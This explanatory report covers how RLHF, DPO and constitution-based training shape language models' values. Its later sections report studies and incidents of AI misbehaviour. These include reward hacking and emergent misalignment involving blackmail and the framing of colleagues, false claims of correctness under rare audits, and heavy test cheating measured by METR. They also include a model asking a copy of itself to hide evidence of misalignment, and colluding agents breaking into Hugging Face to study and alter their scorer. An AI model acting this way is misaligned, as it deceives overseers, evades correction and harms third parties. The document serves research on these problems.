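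Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they used came from contractors who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions and had to guess from the prompt what an unseen customer wanted. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, the researchers told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers cared about. The researchers also asked contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged its answers to simple questions.

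### How the penalty limits the reward

In the last step, training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not a person's rationality. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best policy for a prompt x:

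π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the replies y add up to 1.

Suppose Anna asks a chatbot what it thinks of her short story. Reply A only praises it, and reply B also points out that the ending is weak. The reference model gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, the reward model scores B 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The higher reward multiplies B's probability by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, giving 1.48 against 0.8 for A. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives B a new probability of about 65 per cent. The table, which sets A's score at 0, shows why the policy stops at about 65 per cent.

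| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives B 20% of the time, like the reference model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gives B 65% of the time | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Always gives B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With the same reward model and a β of 2, B's probability would rise only to 29 per cent. If β stayed at 0.5 but the reference model had given B a probability of 2 per cent, it would reach only 13 per cent. How often Anna hears about her ending therefore depends on what the raters chose, how the reward model extended their choices to her story, and how often the reference model offered criticism.

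Developers then deploy the policy without the reward model, which was the closest thing in the process to a separate record of what people want. The reward model affects the chatbot that talks to Anna only through the policy's weights, where its effect is mixed with everything the chatbot learned earlier. In practice, training also only approximates the ideal policy.

### Training without a reward model

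Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards, so that a policy and its reference model together imply a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two replies. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the raters' choices. For each pair, it reduces the loss

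−log σ( β · log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) )

where w is the reply the rater preferred, l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If 73 raters in 100 prefer the reply that criticizes Anna's ending, the loss is smallest when the difference inside the brackets is 1, and the policy reaches that difference by giving B 65 per cent. In theory, both methods arrive at the same place.

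Anyone with both the policy and the reference model can recover the implied reward. For B it is 0.5 × log(0.65 / 0.2), or about 0.59, and for A it is 0.5 × log(0.35 / 0.8), or about −0.41, so B's reward is 1 point higher. The policy alone is not enough, because someone who wrongly assumed an evenly split reference model would calculate a difference of about 0.3.

This looks like an exception to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not reveal a reward function. The calculation works only because the planner is known, which here is the formula that turns a reference model, a reward and a β into a policy. The recovered reward describes how training changed the model, and the model itself need not represent or pursue it.

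### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can replace much of the human rating with a written document. Anthropic began training its Claude models this way in 2023, using a method called Constitutional AI. *Living constitutions* and other recent papers treat it as one of the main ways to align language models, and *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its original two stages. First, a model that people have trained to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticizes each answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers train a model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of replies, and a feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits a principle drawn at random from a list. If it gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.6, the pair gets a label of 75 per cent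 for B (0.6 out of 0.8). These labels replace human comparisons.

The values in such a model come partly from whoever wrote the principles and partly from how the feedback model learned to apply them in its own training. *Living constitutions* (2026) notes that the feedback can be no better than the model that gives it. The principles can be surprisingly vague, though. In a 2023 experiment that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes, a model with only one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, detected harm better than a model trained with RLHF. More specific principles gave developers finer control over particular behaviours.

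Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (Azar 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). The earlier one was a list of separate principles. Anthropic says the new one gives reasons because it wants Claude to apply broad principles to situations that no specific rule covers. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations, write replies that fit the stated values, and rank possible replies, all of which Anthropic can use to train later models. The same text can therefore shape both the examples a model imitates and the rankings used to reward it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

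A document of this kind doesn't fix how much each principle counts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made the weights explicit. They used a Claude model to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with harmful acts, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models scored replies on each criterion and also ranked the replies as wholes. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the rankings, so that the reward became

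r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where each s is a reply's score on one criterion and each w is its weight. The fitted weights turned out to reward agreeing with the user's opinions. After the researchers changed that weight to a penalty, the trained models' answers depended much less on what users said they believed. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful and also more harmful.

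Gaebler and colleagues argue that this separates what judges happen to prefer from what developers want a model to optimize. The separation exists in the reward, where a developer can inspect it, but not in the trained model. They also optimized only lightly, picking the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed set and training the model to imitate it. A policy optimized harder for high scores might produce replies that satisfy the graders without meeting the criteria.

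Researchers at OpenAI have used written criteria for reinforcement learning itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with its own list of what a good reply should do. In one, the user asks whether a medical study the chatbot cited earlier is real, and a good reply withdraws the claim without inventing another citation.

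### Values that the raters did not supply

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a layer that outputs a score to a language model, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model learned in pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a simple way to look for the effects, by asking a question with a one-word answer and recording the score of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. When asked for the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". The same developer had trained a reward model based on Meta's Llama on the same comparisons, and it gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom".

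Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that, across ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the question, models based on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those based on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

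To check that pretraining was responsible, they trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then changed little. The two models came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Another pair, trained by a method that keeps more of the original language model intact, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

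Christian and colleagues also used the relationship behind DPO to compare the language models themselves. They treated a Llama model as if it were a Gemma model trained on an unknown reward, and calculated that reward from the two models' probabilities. The top word was again "Freedom", while "Love" came next to last. Pretraining therefore affects an RLHF model's values by shaping both the reference model, which the penalty keeps the policy close to, and the reward model, which scores the policy.

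These experiments mostly used one-word answers, and "Love" and "Freedom" are both reasonable ones. The human comparisons probably contained little evidence about which is greater, so the reward models kept their initial tendency. The result is weaker evidence about questions on which raters gave clear and frequent judgments.

### Which stage shifts a model's values

Supervised training, in which a model imitates example replies, seems to matter more than its place in the process suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models, during training, 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the position in question.

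The models' positions changed quickly at the start of supervised training, and the direction depended on the examples. Training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, in which most of the relevant replies were neutral, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on synthetic instructions and replies, most of which took the supportive side, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. People chose both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them views on immigration.

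Preference training usually changed less. The table shows how many points it added to the probability of a supportive answer when using UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for some of them but not for the 27 points on climate change. They explain the small changes by noting that the two replies in a typical pair differ in length, tone or style, but rarely in values. To test this, they took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and another popular set of comparisons, had a language model write a reply on either side of the issue for each prompt, and marked the supportive reply as preferred. On immigration, DPO then raised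 the Llama model's probability of a supportive answer by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO moved the model further when the penalty was weaker, as the formula for the best policy predicts.

A Google DeepMind team found something similar in much larger models. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised training, and compared them with the released versions. The two versions behaved much alike on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. The team warned against assuming that this held for other companies' models. In a follow-up post, the team reported that deleting the training examples that display a bad trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. One trait they studied was a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test.

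Reinforcement learning can change a model's values if the feedback is about values. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about beneficial traits, and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was about 9 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and cheating in tests unrelated to health. OpenAI ran the training and the evaluations, some of which were internal. The result still fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, because these rewards distinguished between replies by the traits they showed, and most comparison data doesn't.

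### What happens when raters disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but to save money the project collected only one judgment for most comparisons. The reward model was trained to treat that judgment as correct.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on comparisons from people with different preferences ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each reply by how often it wins against the others. Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to Anna's question about her story. Sixty of them rank the blunt reply first, the tactful one second and the evasive one last. The other forty rank the tactful reply first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last.

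| Reply | Wins against the first rival | Wins against the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% (tactful) | 60% (evasive) | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% (blunt) | 100% (evasive) | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% (blunt) | 0% (tactful) | 20% |

The tactful reply gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the blunt one. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to these votes, puts the tactful reply about 0.3 points ahead. That gap implies that 58 per cent of raters would choose it over the blunt one, but only 40 per cent would. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this rule favours compromises to which no group strongly objects and ranks polarizing replies lower. That may be sensible for one chatbot that serves everybody, but an assistant that knew Anna's θ would not give her the tactful reply if she was one of the sixty who prefer the blunt one.

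An accurate reward model would at least give nearly equal scores to two replies that split the raters evenly, but in practice reward models often don't. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between the two scores was about as wide for disputed pairs as for pairs on which raters agreed, even when researchers trained the models on every rater's label. A policy trained on these scores therefore can't learn from them where raters disagreed.

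Some ratings may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold or made them up on the spot. Raters can also use the same word differently, with one calling a reply helpful because it is informative and another because it is comforting. In two sets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the raters who contradicted themselves most leaned in a particular direction, so their answers didn't cancel out. In 18.6 per cent of cases, removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whose ratings are counted. The people removed may still have had real views and answered inconsistently because the question was hard.

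### How RLHF compares with the other designs

RLHF looks a little like an assistance game because its designers also treat the person's reward as unknown and try to learn it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presents the separate reward model as an advantage because it splits learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. The paper leaves aside whose preferences the reward model should contain.

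The two differ in how the agent uses the reward model. An assistance robot holds probabilities over many versions of θ and pursues the true one. During RLHF, the policy maximizes a single estimate, and its own replies can affect the feedback used to form that estimate. InstructGPT's training episodes also ended after each reply. If the policy asked Anna a clarifying question, it earned the reward model's score for the question but nothing for the better answer it could have given next. A deployed chatbot works out a lot about Anna from her messages, so it has something like a belief about what she wants, but the RLHF objective doesn't make it choose the reply that is best for her on average across the possibilities in that belief.

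Approval-direction is a closer match. Raters judge single replies, and the reward model predicts their judgements, much as Arthur predicts Hugh's. Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. But Arthur consults his predictions before every action and always takes the highest-rated one, whereas the policy in the example gives the higher-rated reply 65 per cent of the time, without consulting any predictions. If Hugh decided he disliked criticism of short stories, Arthur would stop offering it as soon as his predictions changed. An RLHF model would continue until its developers collected new comparisons and trained it again. The raters are also far from Christiano's ideal overseer, who considers each action at length with good advice.

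Imitation learning supplies the first half of the process and limits the second. A very large β would keep the policy imitating the contractors' replies and its pretraining text, while a β close to zero would let it give whichever reply scored highest. The main safety argument for imitators is that a faithful one does something no person would do only as often as its errors allow. At values of β in between, that argument applies only in part. Suppose the reference model gives a terrible reply a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above every other reply. With β at 0.5, an error of 5 points raises its probability to about 2 per cent, and an error of 10 points raises it to more than 99 per cent. Training can reinforce only the replies that the policy happens to produce, so a short run might never come across this one, but a longer run would have more chances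 to find it.

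## Whether trained models pursue the feedback itself

RLHF trains a model to earn high scores, but a model can earn high scores without trying to. After training, it might treat people's judgements as evidence of what they want, take whatever action it predicts they would rate highest, or try to raise the score itself. All three can produce the same behaviour as long as the scores are accurate.

Suppose developers train Anna's chatbot by having a grader score its answers to questions. The chatbot might aim to help Anna, aim for a high score, or just give the kind of answer that scored well before, out of habit. The table compares a question it can answer with one it can't, where the grader accepts confident guesses.

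| What moves the chatbot | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Anna | Answers correctly | Admits that it doesn't know |
| Getting a high score | Answers correctly | Guesses confidently |
| Habit | Answers correctly | Does whatever scored well on similar questions |

If the developers use only questions that the chatbot can answer, all three motives lead to the same score, and training can't favour any of them. Suppose instead that 5 questions in 100 are too hard, and that a guess earns 1 point while admitting ignorance earns 0. A chatbot that wants to help Anna earns 95 points and one that wants a high score earns 100, so training pushes against the wish to help, at least on hard questions. But a chatbot that wants to help Anna and has also picked up a habit of bluffing on hard questions earns 100 points too. So if the finished chatbot bluffs, this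 suggests that its training rewarded bluffing, but it doesn't show that the chatbot cares about scores.

### Reward as a reinforcer

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will not usually aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating a pizza over eating the pizza without the reward.

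His argument starts from what reward does during training. In the basic policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, the network takes action a in situation s, earns reward r, and training changes its weights w by

Δw = η · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation, and η sets the size of the step. The reward only multiplies the change, so the network doesn't have to observe or represent the reward.

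Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognize the rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot works out that the button changes its weights. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, since training has never strengthened thoughts about it. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons and leaves rubbish lying around.

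Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce reward optimizers, though many people expect it to, and cites human evolution as a counterexample. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't show that real agents will become reward optimizers either, because they assume conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action.

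Turner limits the claim in several ways. He expects agents to have some weaker desire for reward, and he accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake. In a note from 2023, he restricted the essay to methods such as PPO that don't plan with a model of the world. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers make chatbots.

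### How a policy could come to aim at the score

A model's pretraining data includes text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning. If its reasoning for a high-scoring answer includes "the grader will check this", training can strengthen that thought along with the rest. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, a model could also pursue reward without altering the function.

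Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is a simple goal, and a model that has it needs no extra reasoning to see why it should score well, whereas a model with another goal would have to work out that scoring well served that goal. But the same reasoning supports several similar motives. For example, a model that simply wanted to pass whatever test it was given would also do well in training, and it would still try to pass tests when no reward was at stake.

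Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, pictures an agent that plans as a planner with desires and a simple-minded "demon" that edits those desires to match the rewards that arrive. Together they maximize reward, but the planner pursues only its desires. For example, a child learns early that eating sweets predicts a certain reward. When she later learns about the brain signals that accompany it, she doesn't start to crave them, because her liking for sweets already predicts the reward and leaves no error for the demon to correct. Byrnes therefore expects a desire for reward to be one desire among many.

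This is only partly reassuring. By default, a planner that understands its situation has a reason to sabotage the demon, since the demon might edit away what the planner wants. An agent that doesn't care about reward may therefore resist correction more.

### What models learn along with cheating

Studies of reward hacking can test whether reward alone determines what a model becomes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious people and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model.

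The researchers trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that it had to cheat to pass them, and its instructions described ways to cheat. They then measured its behaviour in other settings. An AI auditor held test conversations with the model, and a judge scored these on eight kinds of misconduct. Two further scenarios gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment, and to frame a colleague to expand its own trading programme. The researchers averaged the ten results to give each trained model a score from 0 to 1.

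Five training runs produced cheating models with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, the researchers added a sentence to the training instructions to explain that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Those models also learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that never had. Successful cheats earned the same reward in both conditions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. What the models learned seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context.

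Jose and Stastny also tried to change what reward hacking meant to the model before it learned to cheat. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents, written by language models, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. When it later learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs.

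| How the researchers framed cheating | What the model said about cheating | Misalignment after it learned to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No special framing | Less favourable | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| A sentence in the training instructions | Not the point of this test | About the same as models that never cheated |
| 56,000 documents beforehand | Favourable, even under challenge | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The model's stated view of cheating therefore did not predict how training would change the model. Documents could sometimes steer training, though. A separate set said that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, and it led a cheating model to give many more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can create a new association but can't override one that pretraining has already built, such as the link between cheating and being bad.

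They tested one model in one environment, and the documents were very little text compared with the pretraining data. The documents had also raised the model's score on the blackmail scenario before it learned to cheat, though the main result held without that scenario. The experiment also does not identify a motive. The cheating models may have acquired bad aims, or they may have been playing a character that cheats, as earlier work on pretrained models as simulators of characters would suggest.

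A replication at the UK AI Security Institute found a less regular pattern. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Some models learned about the cheats from their instructions and others from invented documents. Cheating emerged in most runs, but misalignment varied greatly from test to test.

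| Model | Source of the cheats | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, and an Olmo 7B model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating was not the only possible cause. When the researchers combined documents with instructions, the largest model ended up less misaligned than it was at the start.

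They also found that a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to its motive. When they raised the penalty for departing from the original model, Olmo 32B still cheated, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting means asking for bad behaviour during training so that a model won't learn it as a general trait. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it when training models on example answers. If the examples contained code that worked only on the tests provided, they changed the prompts to request such code. The prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training also worked best as inoculation. One explanation is that a model learns little about how to behave in general from doing what it was told.

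The Institute's replication did not clearly confirm this. A reader pointed out that the prompt inviting the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates and wide error bars made their inoculation results hard to interpret.

Even when inoculation seems to work, the model may still have the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests on versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code under the instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant". These models misbehaved under harmless instructions that looked nothing like the training prompt, including one to understand the tone and context of a post. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. An evaluation that used only a few prompts could therefore miss the trait.

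### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a high score and one that pursues doing the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Researchers can separate them by changing what the model believes the grader likes. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does this by training two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents that imply opposite grader preferences, then giving both copies the same task.

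Suppose one copy of Anna's chatbot reads that graders like long answers, and another copy reads that they like short ones. If the chatbot serves Anna, both copies should give her answers of about the same length, but if it pursues the grader's verdict, the lengths should differ. OpenAI, which published an account of the same method, says that telling the model about the grader in a prompt is unreliable because models can be suspicious of such claims.

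Even if the copies diverged, they might not be pursuing the feedback itself, because a chatbot trying to give people what they want might take the grader's preferences as evidence of what that is. If the copies didn't diverge, the documents might have changed what the model said about graders without affecting what it did. Jose and Stastny's results make this a real possibility, though their documents did successfully implant new associations, and a preference about length would be one.

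### Saying what pleases

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In an example from an older Anthropic study of reward tampering, a model rates a user's poem highly even though its private reasoning shows that it knows the poem is bad. The reasoning is evidence of what the model believes about the poem, but much weaker evidence of what it believes about the user, who may want encouragement more than criticism.

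A model that gives a user false praise may be serving her if she wants encouragement. If the model knows she wants an honest opinion, the praise shows that her wishes didn't determine the answer, but the model still may not be pursuing a score. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to an AI judge's rankings and found that the weights rewarded agreement with the user, so training on such rankings could make flattery a habit. Telling these cases apart would require a conversation that makes the user's wish for honesty plain and a grader known to reward praise.

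IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an honesty experiment in which models had no user to please. The models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim their answers were correct whether or not they were.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for claiming to be right, loses 5 if an audit catches a false claim, and earns 0 for admitting a mistake. If audits happen 5 per cent of the time, a false claim earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 points on average, so training favours it. Admitting the mistake scores higher only if audits happen more than one time in six. But a model that always writes "correct" without checking earns just as much as one that knows the answer is wrong and lies. The experiment shows that the scores shaped what the models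 reported. To show that the models knowingly made false claims, the researchers would need separate evidence of what the models believed about each answer.

### An estimate that depends on cheating

Models also cheat on tests that aren't designed to make them cheat. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

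| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026), the lowest of three estimates puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

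The gap between 11 and 270 hours shows how much passing a test can differ from doing what the testers asked, but it doesn't show why the model cheated. METR defines cheating by what a model does, whatever its reasons, and thinks the wording of the tasks and surrounding prompts can affect how often it happens. A model might have learned in training that exploiting flaws in a test is acceptable, or it might have treated passing as the whole task.

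Concealment is better evidence that a model knows people would object. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, because more serious tendencies would probably have come to light too. If future models misbehave less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

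### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

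The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break by the permitted method. The agents' instructions made clear that they would fail if they used any other method. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. Greenblatt's summary (2026) likewise lists learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack.

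According to the investigators, the agents understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet over 90 per cent of those active in the exchange at the time quickly joined in. They knew enough about what people wanted to recognise that people didn't want this, but they did it anyway. An approval-directed agent with the same knowledge would have predicted a very low rating for the plan and dropped it.

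Several details suggest the agents were pursuing a passing score. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had succeeded, and at least 20 per cent of them showed a clear interest in altering those records. Their behaviour thus followed their belief about the scorer even though it was false, which is the pattern the test with two copies is meant to detect. Human opinion seems to have mattered less, as Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

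But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help only the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. The agents wrote that their research would be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases, and agents may have mistaken requests from other agents for instructions. One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do it. That fits much of the behaviour, but only if "completing the task" meant getting a pass, because the instructions prohibited the agents' methods.

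The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which the UK experiments showed can misdescribe what a model is doing. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the investigators found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so they can't say whether the agents had come to value a passing score for itself or had learned, over many tasks, that looking for a way past the scorer was how such tasks are done.
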